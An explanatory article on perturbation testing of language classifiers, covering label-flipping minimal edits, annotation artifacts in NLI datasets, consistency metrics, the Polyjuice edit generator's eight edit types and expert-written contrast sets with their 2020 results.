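# Perturbation types in language model testing and the search for label-flipping edits

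## Minimal edits, labels and label flips

Perturbation testing examines a language model by changing one small thing in an input and comparing the model's answers before and after. The tester starts from an example with a known correct answer and makes an *edit*, such as adding "not", turning "two" into "three", swapping a word or deleting a phrase. The *gold label* is the correct answer, as human judges or a fixed rule determine it. A label-flipping edit changes the gold label, and a label-preserving edit does not. A model that processes its input properly changes its answer when the gold label changes and otherwise keeps it.

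Researchers use edits because a model can score well on an ordinary test set by relying on accidental patterns in the wording of the data, and they can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

### Four tasks

In sentiment classification, the model labels a sentence, typically from a film review, as positive or negative. In duplicate-question detection, it classifies two questions as duplicates if they have the same meaning. Joshua New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of duplicates: "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question about choosing between the two languages. Both tasks are among the nine language tasks in the *GLUE* benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018).

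*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that holds the answer. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. The answer is no, because the passage mentions only one appearance in the finals, which they lost.

Edit studies use natural language inference (NLI) more than any other task. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the best-known dataset, SNLI, with about 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly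 true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people had chosen. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs, so some gold labels are less secure than others.

### Annotation artifacts

An SNLI worker who needs a definitely false caption can write one quickly by including "not" or "nobody". For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". When many workers do this, negation words become a sign of the label "contradiction", whatever the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named such accidental links between wording and label *annotation artifacts*. To measure these artifacts, they trained a simple text classifier on the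 hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly without the premises that the inference task depends on. Always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%.

A normal test set cannot expose this. Dataset builders usually collect all their examples in the same way and then split them at random into training and test data, so the workers' habits appear in both. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test data. A model that has learned that "cat" means contradiction therefore still answers correctly on the test set, and more test data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

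Filtering helps somewhat. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (Easy) and wrong (Hard). The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. But they warned that filtering can create new artifacts. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

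Minimal edits change the label but keep nearly all the wording, including the artifacts, so the old clue points to the wrong answer at least some of the time. There is decent evidence that this works. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,100 diagnostic NLI examples by making small changes to existing sentences. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored close to chance on these examples, with 32.7% when trained on SNLI and 36.4% when trained on MNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources.

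Artifacts still occur. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports them in NLI data written by language models, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) looks for them in the evidence that accompanies fact-checking claims labelled "not enough information". But the extent to which models depend on them has changed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on newly written NLI pairs. The models scored 93% to 98% on pairs without the best-known clues, so they can draw the inference without those clues. Yet with every noun deleted, all eight kept more of their above-chance performance on pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the clue-free pairs (37% to 57%). Most pairs had a label from only one volunteer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction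 was the same for every model. A model could therefore score well on MNLI either by drawing the inference or by using the clues.

### Gold-label flips and prediction flips

An edit can change the gold label, and it can change the model's answer. These are separate events, and a test has to record both. A change in the model's answer is a *prediction flip*, whether or not the gold label moved. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, O(x) for the gold label and x′ for the edited input. If the model was right about x, there are four possible outcomes:

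| | Answer changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Answer stays: f(x′) = f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label changes: O(x′) ≠ O(x)** | Correct change | Missed change (under-sensitivity) |
| **Gold label stays: O(x′) = O(x)** | Unwarranted change (over-sensitivity, the usual adversarial example) | Correct stability |

With three or more labels, a "correct change" also requires that f(x′) equal O(x′). For example, if an edit changes the gold label from entailment to neutral and the model's prediction changes from entailment to contradiction, the new prediction is still wrong.

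Most early work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, concerned over-sensitivity, where a model changes its answer when it shouldn't. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, inserted distracting sentences into passages without changing the correct answer and tested whether the systems' answers changed. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for cases where a model keeps its answer when it should change it. In one passage, the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo", and their model gave that name with 98% probability when asked what the fort became. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the passage no longer contained an answer, but the model still gave "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

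Training a model to ignore edits that preserve the label can make it more likely to miss edits that flip it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained the language model BERT on MNLI while randomly swapping words for synonyms, to teach it that such swaps don't matter. Afterwards, a search for synonym swaps that wrongly changed its answer succeeded on 11% of examples, down from 36%. But a search for antonym swaps that wrongly left its answer unchanged succeeded on 63%, up from 56%. (The researchers assumed that an antonym flips the label, which they acknowledge is only mostly true, so the antonym figures probably include some cases where the model was right to keep its answer.) Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had found the same tradeoff in image classifiers. When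 Chen and colleagues trained on synonyms and antonyms together, the two rates were about 26% and 34%, both below their original levels. A test made only of label-preserving edits would have shown the benefit of synonym training but missed the increase in antonym failures.

Much larger models also miss changes. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six mid-2025 models programming problems with a key word reversed, such as "max" changed to "min", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. When the function kept its descriptive name, only 54% of the programs failed those tests; the rest still solved the original problem. The 54% may overstate how often the models followed the change, since a broken program would also fail the old tests. The experiment detects prediction flips but doesn't measure how many were correct.

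The gold label also needs to be checked after an edit. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports that many edits researchers had assumed would preserve the label changed it or left human raters in disagreement about it. If nobody relabels the edited example, a model that correctly changes its prediction can be marked as over-sensitive.

### One pair through four edits

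The premise "Two dogs are running in a park" and the hypothesis "Two dogs are outdoors" have the label entailment. The table shows four common types of edit, each applied to the original pair. The last column gives the answers of an imaginary rule that ignores the premise. The rule outputs "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negation or a word for sleep, and otherwise "entailment" if it contains "outdoors".

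| Edit type | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Premise-blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two dogs are running in a park | Two dogs are outdoors | Entailment | Entailment |
| Negation | Two dogs are running in a park | Two dogs are **not** outdoors | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Quantifier | Two dogs are running in a park | **Three** dogs are outdoors | Contradiction | Entailment |
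| Substitution | Two dogs are running in a park | Two dogs are **asleep** | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Deletion | Two dogs are running | Two dogs are outdoors | Neutral | Entailment |

The negation contradicts the premise, and so does the substitution, because dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time. Without "in a park", the dogs might be running down a corridor, so we can't tell whether they are outdoors.

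The label for "three" is less obvious, because two dogs in a park don't rule out three dogs being outdoors somewhere else. The label is contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues discuss this with the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but are neutral if there may have been two. For SNLI, they had both sentences describe a single photo, which largely resolves the ambiguity. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, likewise label a change from "two children" to "three children" as a contradiction. The same edit would produce a neutral pair under a convention that let the sentences describe different scenes.

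The imaginary rule gets three of the five right, using clues that exist in real data. Gururangan and colleagues found "outdoors" among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI, and negation words and "sleeping" among the signs of contradiction. A tester who tried only the negation and the substitution would see the rule's answer change correctly both times and might conclude that it understood the sentences. Its failures on the number and the deletion show that it doesn't. The deletion would expose any method that ignores the premise, because it changes the label without changing the hypothesis.

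Whether an edit flips a label depends on both the edit and the task. None of the four edits changes a sentiment label. The two sentences express no opinion, but either one becomes a positive line from a film review when it follows the words "In the charming opening scene". The line stays positive if the dogs are not outdoors, if there are three of them, if they are asleep, or if the park is removed. Changing "charming" to "tedious" flips the sentiment, but the line about the park, used as a premise, still entails that two dogs are outdoors.

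Whether a one-word swap flips the label also depends on the starting label. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of two duplicate questions makes them non-duplicates, but hardly any one-word swap turns two unrelated questions into duplicates. Chen and colleagues left non-duplicate questions and neutral NLI pairs out of their antonym tests for this reason. The replaced word also has to matter to the inference. In their example, a speaker says that the weather is great and that everyone should go out and have fun. If "great" is changed to "bad", the sentence still entails that they should have some outdoor activities.

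### Consistency

The original pair and its four edited versions form a *contrast set*: an example together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different gold label. Accuracy counts correct answers one at a time. *Consistency*, which Gardner and colleagues proposed for contrast sets, counts whole sets:

consistency = (sets in which the model answers every member correctly) ÷ (all sets)

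Suppose a model takes three sets of five:

| Set | Correct answers | Whole set correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| B | 4 of 5 | No |
| C | 4 of 5 | No |

Its accuracy is 13 out of 15 (87%), and its consistency is 1 out of 3 (33%). Each of the two mistakes lowers accuracy by one fifteenth and consistency by one third, because they are in different sets. If both had been in set C, accuracy would still be 87%, but consistency would be 67%. When sets are of equal size, consistency can never be higher than accuracy, and the gap depends on how the mistakes are distributed across the sets. The premise-blind rule has 60% accuracy on the two-dogs set, but that set adds nothing to its consistency.

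Larger sets are also harder to get entirely right, so comparing consistency across datasets is risky. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets every example right in 81% of sets of two but only 59% of sets of five. For film reviews, where each set had one edited version, Gardner and colleagues measured 84.2% accuracy on the edited examples and 77.8% consistency. For NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs, each set had about two edited versions, and the figures were 61.1% and 30.1%. The gap is much larger for NLVR2, but randomly scattered mistakes would have given a consistency of about 29%.

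## The eight edit types of the Polyjuice generator

The edits to the two-dogs pair belonged to four types. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit list of edit types, with eight. Polyjuice is a program that writes edited versions of a sentence using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A user can ask it for a particular type of edit, such as a negation. To train it for this, the researchers needed thousands of sentence pairs labeled by type, so they had to define the types precisely enough for a program to recognize them.

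### The list

The table applies each type to the sentence "Two children chased a dog in the park".

| Type | What the edit does | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a negating word | Two children **did not chase** a dog in the park |
| Quantifier | Adds or changes a number or another word of quantity | **Three** children chased a dog in the park |
| Shuffle | Moves or swaps key phrases | **A dog** chased **two children** in the park |
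| Lexical | Replaces one word or short noun phrase with another of the same grammatical kind | Two children **petted** a dog in the park |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and leaves the grammar of the rest alone | Two children chased a dog **after school** |
| Insert | Adds a detail and leaves the grammar of the rest alone | Two children chased a **small** dog in the park |
| Delete | Removes a detail and leaves the grammar of the rest alone | Two children chased a dog |
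| Restructure | Changes the grammatical structure, for example from active to passive | Two children **were chased by** a dog in the park |

The types describe the form of an edit, not its effect on meaning. The shuffle and the restructuring in the table are different types, but both results describe a dog chasing two children. Edits of the same type can also have very different effects. Replacing "chased" with "petted" and replacing it with "pursued" are both lexical edits, but the second leaves the meaning almost unchanged.

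### How a sentence pair gets its type

A program first tags every word in the original and edited sentences with its part of speech. It then builds a dependency tree for each sentence, linking each word to the word it modifies or completes, and compares the two sentences. If the edit adds or removes a negating word, the pair is a candidate for negation. If the same words are among both those removed and those added, they have probably moved, which suggests a shuffle. If one word has replaced another with the same tag, the edit is lexical. If the tree has gained or lost a branch but is otherwise the same, the edit is an insertion or a deletion.

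Many pairs differ in more than one way. "It is great for kids" and "It is not great for children" differ by a negation and a lexical swap. Wu and colleagues gave each such pair the type of the change that affects the meaning most. They measured this with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. "Great" and "not great" are further apart than "kids" and "children", so the pair counts as a negation.

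Some edits could reasonably go under two or three types. Changing "great for kids" to "great for no one" counts as negation, although it looks like a lexical swap. Wu and colleagues' published code includes a function that returns the edit type for any pair of sentences. For "it's great for kids" and "It is great for kids but not for any adults", it returns negation, although the edit only adds words and would otherwise be an insertion. Changing "two" to "three" changes a quantity, but it also replaces one word with another of the same kind, as a lexical edit does. Changing "two children" to "no children" is both a change of quantity and a negation. Counts of edits by type therefore depend partly on which type takes priority.

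Insertion and deletion are inverse edits. Changing "Two children chased a dog" to "Two children chased a dog in the park" is an insertion, and the reverse change is a deletion. The training data reflect this symmetry. One of the sources, a set of inference examples called HANS, supplied 3,926 pairs of each type.

In natural language inference, whether the tester inserts or deletes text matters less than which sentence the tester edits. Deleting "in a park" from the premise made the two-dogs pair neutral, and inserting a detail such as "small" into the hypothesis can also make a pair neutral. In both cases, the hypothesis then contains something the premise doesn't support. Deleting a detail from the hypothesis preserves an entailment, because the shorter sentence claims less.

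### Training the generator

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts with four parts, in a fixed order:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | It is great for kids. |
| Name of the type (the "control code") | negation |
| Edited sentence with blanks | It is ___ for kids. |
| Words for the blanks | not great |

Once GPT-2 is trained, a user supplies the first part of the text and the model continues it. The user can also supply the edit type and the blanks to control what kind of edit Polyjuice makes and where. A blank can stand for a word, a phrase or the whole sentence.

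The training pairs came from six existing datasets and additional sentences from three others. The six datasets included expert-written contrast sets, crowd workers' rewrites of film reviews, and two large collections of paraphrases and near-paraphrases. The researchers left out pairs of duplicate questions and rewrites of SNLI examples because they wanted to test Polyjuice on those tasks.

Wu and colleagues took at most 10,000 pairs of each type from each dataset to balance the types, but the counts were still very uneven. There were 44,750 lexical pairs, 9,549 negations and only 3,462 quantifier edits, which is about 2% of the pairs across the eight types. They argue that the smaller counts are enough, because negations and quantifier edits rely on a few recurring words such as "not" and "more than". A further 32,529 pairs had a ninth label, "global".

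ParaNMT, a collection of sentence pairs that are supposed to be paraphrases, supplied 2,797 of the negation pairs. A paraphrase can add a "not", as when "expensive" becomes "not cheap". So even for negation, GPT-2 learned from both pairs that change the meaning and pairs that preserve it.

Naming an edit type makes Polyjuice more likely to produce it but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers tested each type on 300 prompts and counted a success if at least one of the top three outputs had the right type. With negation as the control code, Polyjuice succeeded on 47% of prompts, compared with 5% for a version trained without codes. For quantifiers, the code raised the rate only from 50% to 56%. Some failures were unavoidable, since "the movie is good" has nothing to shuffle. Others occurred because the model tended to make certain edits whatever type the user had asked for, such as changing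 "two" in "two dogs are running".

Some combinations of type and blanks produce nonsense, so a filter compares the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the original and edited sentences, and drops the edit if the probability falls too far. The filter checks only fluency, so a fluent edit can still contradict itself, as in "It is great for kids but not for anyone", one of the sample outputs in the published code. The filter also misses some leftover blank markers, which *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports in some Polyjuice outputs.

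Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label. The published code gives three sample outputs for "It is great for kids" with no edit type requested. Only "It is bad for kids too" flips the sentiment. The other two are "It is great even for kids" and the original sentence with a contraction. *AutoCAD* (2022), which describes a generator that does aim for a label, points out that people therefore still have to label Polyjuice's outputs.

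### Human labels and contrast sets

Wu and colleagues hired crowd workers to label the edits. In each of 22 rounds, a worker saw an original example with three edited versions, judged whether each version was valid and chose its label. Two rounds had known answers, which the researchers used to exclude careless workers. Two people labeled each edit, and it stayed in the data only if they chose the same label and at least one considered it valid. One of the researchers also labeled 100 sentiment edits and agreed with the workers on 88%. That is good for crowd work, but up to one label in eight may be open to dispute. Inference labels are usually harder to agree on than sentiment labels.

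Labeling an edit is much faster than writing one. Workers took a median of 10 seconds to label each edit, or about 36 seconds per usable NLI edit after the researchers removed unreliable workers and clumsy sentences. People writing NLI edits by hand had needed about two minutes each, before any quality control. From this comparison, the paper estimates that labeling takes around 70% less effort.

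The saving is smaller for anyone who wants only label-flipping edits. To build contrast sets for sentiment, NLI and duplicate questions, the researchers discarded every edit that had the same label as its original, which was 40% to 63% of them, depending on the task. At those rates, each usable NLI edit that flips the label would take roughly 60 to 100 seconds of labeling, which is still less than two minutes.

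The models did worse on the edited examples in all three tasks. The NLI model, a version of RoBERTa (an improved BERT) further trained on inference examples, was right on 91.6% of the original examples and 72.3% of the edited ones, and its consistency was 56.4%. If each set had contained only one edited version, consistency would have been at least 63.9%, because the two error rates add up to 36.1%. So at least some sets contained several edited versions, and the consistency figure isn't directly comparable with one from sets of two.

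These scores describe classifiers from around 2020, each trained on one task, and do not estimate how a current model would do. The 19-point drop still shows that the original test examples overstated this classifier's performance. It measures only one kind of failure, because every edit in these contrast sets flipped the gold label. A model that changed its answer too readily would not have lost points for it.

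The label-preserving edits were still useful in training. Wu and colleagues trained an NLI model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,574 Polyjuice edits, some with flipped labels and some without, and compared it with a model trained on ordinary examples only. On SNLI the two did about equally well (85.3% and 85.7%). The edits raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points on four of five harder test sets and made no difference on the fifth. Human-written edits gave similar gains. In sentiment classification, though, making edited examples a large proportion of the training data reduced accuracy on book reviews.

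### Edits that people don't think of

A generator may also produce edits that a person would not try. Wu and colleagues tested this with 13 graduate students and a model that detects duplicate questions. In one example, the model was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. Changing "a friend" to "a woman" in the second question changed the prediction to "not duplicates". Changing "help" to "find" did not change the prediction, even though the edit changed the question's meaning.

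The students saw each example with a score for how much each word had contributed to the model's answer. They could write up to ten edits and see how the model responded, and then had to predict its answers to six new edits. The students were wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing, on Polyjuice edits that the researchers had picked because the word scores were misleading. One reason was that 84% of the students' own edits changed the highest-scoring words, so the students learned little about the rest of the sentence.

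The researchers picked these edits to be surprising, which partly explains the high error rate. They also asked two other graduate students to write surprising edits by hand, and those edits were hard to predict too. The students took one and a half to two hours to write edits for 20 examples.

### "Not", "n't" and "no"

Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to test whether a model relied on the link that Gururangan and colleagues had found between negation words and contradiction.

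One test started from a neutral pair, with the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window". Polyjuice generated three negated hypotheses. The model being tested predicted "contradiction" for "No woman is looking out the window" and "This woman isn't looking out the window", but "neutral" for "This woman is not looking out the window". Neutral is correct for all three, since the premise doesn't specify where anyone is looking. The different predictions for "isn't" and "is not" are especially odd because those two hypotheses differ only by a contraction.

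To find out whether this was typical, the researchers generated negations for 895 hypotheses that the model had correctly classified as neutral, and grouped the edits by pattern. Edits using "not" and edits using "n't" each flipped the answer from neutral to contradiction about 43% of the time, over more than 400 edits apiece, so the difference in the original example was not a general one. Replacing a determiner such as "the" or "a" with "no" flipped the answer much more often, in 167 of 180 cases (92.8%).

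Nobody relabeled the edited pairs, so we don't know exactly how many of these prediction flips were mistakes. Logic suggests that most were, because a premise that leaves a hypothesis open also leaves its negation open. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives the rule that negating the whole hypothesis swaps entailment and contradiction but leaves neutral unchanged. By that rule, all of these flips would be mistakes.

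However, the rule requires the edit to negate the whole claim, and adding a word doesn't always do that. For example, SNLI pairs a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks with the neutral hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". If "not" is added after "is", the hypothesis could mean that she is selling them for some other reason, which leaves the pair neutral, or that she isn't selling them at all, which makes it a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found that crowd workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, so this ambiguity is probably not rare.

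Adding "no" can also make a sentence stronger than the negation of the original. For example, given the premise "Some of the children are playing", the hypothesis "All of the children are playing" is neutral, and so is its negation, "Not all of the children are playing". But "None of the children are playing" contradicts the premise. Changing "the girls" to "no girls" can have the same effect, but changing "a man" to "no man" can't, because "No man is smoking" is the exact negation of "A man is smoking". For edits of that last kind, a flip from neutral to contradiction is always a mistake.

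Human labels give a rough idea of how much these exceptions matter. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) added "not" to the main verb of 500 SNLI hypotheses and had people label the new pairs. The three labels are about equally common in the original dataset, and they would have stayed that way if the rule had always held. After the edit, 41.0% of pairs were contradictions, 37.6% were neutral and 21.4% were entailments.

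But the neutral share did not shrink. If 43% of the neutral pairs had rightly become contradictions, even more pairs with other labels would have had to become neutral to make up for it, which seems unlikely. (The labels themselves are debatable in places. Asher and Bhar argue that many negated SNLI pairs have the wrong label, because "a man is not smoking" is compatible with another man smoking.)

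So the model was probably wrong in most of the cases where "not" flipped its answer, and in a large majority of those where "no" did. Annotation artifacts could plausibly explain the gap. Gururangan and colleagues list "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong signs of contradiction, but their list does not include "not". *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, in MNLI, standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples containing those same four words. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for instance by retraining the model on data without the artifact.

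### Numbers and quantifiers

The result for "no" led the researchers to try other changes to the subject of the sentence. With the same premise about the woman and the baby, the model predicted "neutral" for "Two women are looking out the window", "contradiction" for "Ten women are looking out the window" and "entailment" for a version with "More than one person". Wu and colleagues consider neutral correct for all three. "Entailment" is hard to defend, since the premise contains nothing about anyone looking out.

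They then took pairs that the model had labeled as entailment and changed a number in the hypothesis. For the premise "Two women having drinks at the bar", they held that changing "two women" to "three women" in the hypothesis should turn entailment into contradiction. The model's answer changed in only 64.7% of cases. When the premise didn't contain the number as a word, the rate fell to 30.2%. For example, given a premise about "a boy and a girl", the model accepted that two kids were looking in a store window, and also that three kids were. This suggests that the model was matching number words between the sentences instead of counting.

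However, not every number change should flip the label. If two women are at a bar, then one woman is too, so lowering the number can preserve the entailment. The researchers' labels are also inconsistent. They treat "three women" as contradicting a premise about two, which assumes that the premise mentions everyone there. Under that assumption, "ten women" would contradict a premise about one woman, but they label that pair neutral. The 30.2% is harder to attribute to these problems, because a model that could count should respond about as often whether or not the premise contains the number word.

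The model was also inconsistent with phrases that modify a number. Adding "at least" never changed its answer from entailment, which is correct, since two women are at least two. Adding "only" or "exactly" changed it to neutral 90% of the time. Adding "more than" changed it only 52.6% of the time, although a premise about two women never entails that there are more than two.

### Limits of the list and later generators

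Wu and colleagues call their eight types "certainly not exhaustive". They also warn that Polyjuice may produce some patterns more often than others in unpredictable ways, and that an analyst who relies on it could overlook patterns it rarely generates. For instance, they noticed that it was slightly more likely to produce negative words than positive ones in some contexts. They hoped later generators would give users control without a predefined list of types.

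Researchers still use all or part of the list. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses all eight types to create training data for sentiment and duplicate questions. Others categorize edits differently. In their 2025 tests of programming problems, Ismailov and Asanova use "lexical flip" for swapping any single word, including quantifiers and words such as "max", where Polyjuice would distinguish quantifier from lexical edits. They also delete words in steps of 10% until little of the problem is left, which goes well beyond removing a detail. Results for "lexical" edits or "deletion" can therefore refer to quite different edits in different papers.

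Newer generators use larger language models to write edits, and some, such as *iFlip* (2026), revise an edit repeatedly until a model's answer flips. Comparisons with Polyjuice need some care because generators differ in how much of the text they change. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports a label flip score of 95.8% for Polyjuice on SNLI, against 32.5% for one way of prompting GPT-3.5. But Polyjuice also made much larger changes, with an edit distance of 0.37 compared with 0.10, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. On long film reviews its edit distance was 0.88, so it changed most of the text. Polyjuice was trained on single sentences and short passages, which may be why its edits to long reviews were so large.

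People are still needed to check whether an edit has changed the gold label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models write edits for sentiment, news topics and SNLI, and compared the labels from 15 judge models with those from 90 people. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of flipped labels differed from the human figure by an average of 22.78 percentage points. On SNLI, people found that every edit in the sample had flipped the label, while the judge models' figures were between 14 and 62 points lower. A fully automatic test that relied on one of these judges would therefore have misjudged a large share of its own edits, although the human labels are also uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately.

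## Expert-written contrast sets for ten datasets

One way to avoid unreliable labels is to have experts write and label the edits. Gardner and colleagues did this in 2020 for ten existing datasets, and in most cases the people who edited a dataset had also built it. The ten include film reviews, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, several reading comprehension datasets and a grammar task. None of the ten is an NLI dataset, and *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* noted in 2024 that SNLI still had no expert-written contrast sets.

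### Gaps in the data

Gardner and colleagues explain their reasoning with a picture in which every possible example of a task is a point, colored by its gold label, and a winding line separates the two colors. A real dataset has *systematic gaps*, regions where its builders collected nothing. If the gaps lie where the line bends, a straight line separates the remaining points almost perfectly. The test set has the same gaps as the training set, so a model that has learned the straight line scores well.

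Language varies in too many ways to fill all the gaps, so the researchers propose picking a point from the test set and labeling a few points close to it. If the winding line passes nearby, some of these neighbors have the other color, and the straight line misclassifies them.

DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, has a gap of this kind. Its questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over Wikipedia passages. Many of the passages summarize wars, and many of the questions about them ask which of two events happened first. The passage usually describes the earlier event first, so a model can do well by picking the event mentioned first. Suppose a passage describes a siege in spring and then a battle in autumn. If an expert swaps the two dates, the correct answer changes from the siege to the battle, but a model using the shortcut still picks the siege.

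### The formal definition

Let d(x, x′) be a measure of how different two inputs are, and let ε be a small number. The *local decision boundary* around a test example x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the gold label of x′. It contains every input close to x, together with its correct label. The name is a little confusing, because a boundary is normally the line between two labels and this is the whole labeled neighborhood. Gardner and colleagues define it this way because sentences, unlike points on paper, don't form a continuous space in which anyone could draw a line. The labels are the correct ones, so the definition describes the task and makes no reference to any model.

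A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this neighborhood. The experts usually pick inputs with y′ ≠ y, but the definition also allows label-preserving edits. A model passes the set if f(x′) = y′ for every member.

The researchers left d and ε to the experts' judgment, so the size of a "small" edit varies between datasets. In NLVR2, the task about pairs of photographs, an edit often replaces a single word. In the IMDb film reviews, it may replace several phrases. In one review, "extremely tolerant" becomes "extremely amused" and "quite sick by the end" becomes "quite happy".

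### How the experts chose their edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts first list the abilities a dataset is meant to test, then sample test examples and edit them to vary those abilities. The edits shouldn't introduce new kinds of difficulty, since the aim is to test the original task more thoroughly.

For DROP, the experts used three strategies. They inverted the meaning of part of a question, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". They also reordered events by swapping their order in the question, their order in the passage or their dates. On its own, only swapping the dates changes which event came first. The other two swaps don't change the answer, but they remove the clue that word order provided. Finally, the experts added reasoning steps to some questions about wars and census results, using patterns that were common in the training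 data. Those questions rarely needed several steps, whereas questions about American football often did, such as finding a team's first and last touchdowns and subtracting the yards.

For NLVR2, they changed quantifiers ("at least one dog" to "exactly one dog"), numbers, entities (dogs to cats) and properties (a yellow dog to a green one). In other cases they kept the sentence and replaced a photograph. For example, the statement that there are more dogs on the left than on the right is true if the left picture shows two dogs and the right picture shows one. Replacing the right picture with one of two dogs makes the statement false. A model that relies only on the wording can't get both versions right, because the wording is identical.

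The grammar task was dependency parsing, in which a program builds a tree linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The experts tested a single ambiguity. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The experts changed only the noun phrase after the preposition, which changed the correct tree.

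Edits to BoolQ were harder to plan because its questions come from Google searches and weren't written to test a set list of abilities. The experts changed adjectives, events and entities. For a passage about the White House, they changed "Does the president live in the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?" The answer changes from yes to no because, according to the passage, presidents have lived there only since John Adams.

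### Time per edit, and why no model took part

For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. Changing an NLVR2 sentence took about 30 seconds, and finding a replacement photograph took about two minutes. Film reviews took longer, at about seven minutes each, with three people spending about 70 hours editing and checking 588 reviews. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change, the new noun phrase had to sound natural, and the expert had to redo part of the grammatical annotation.

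The experts wrote their edits without looking at any model's answers. Some dataset builders instead keep only examples that a current model gets wrong. Gardner and colleagues object that this makes a test reflect one model's quirks, when its purpose is to describe the task. They accept trying a model on a few edits at the start to decide which abilities to focus on, but not during the writing.

The researchers also decided against having programs write the edits. A rule can easily produce a paraphrase, but a program usually has to be able to do the task already to change an example's correct label deliberately. Polyjuice later avoided this problem by having people assign the labels. Crowd workers could have written the edits, but the researchers thought it would be hard to explain to them exactly what each dataset was supposed to test.

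They think a dataset's builders should ideally publish contrast sets along with the dataset, before any model has shaped the builders' expectations. They wrote some of their own sets years after the datasets came out, and they acknowledge that existing models may have influenced their work.

### Results from 2020

The models were among the best of their time, and each had been trained on the original dataset for its task. All ten did worse on the edited examples. The table shows six of the results as percentages.

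| Dataset | Task | Edited versions per set | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
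| MATRES | Which of two events in a news story came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Parsing | Where does a prepositional phrase belong? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

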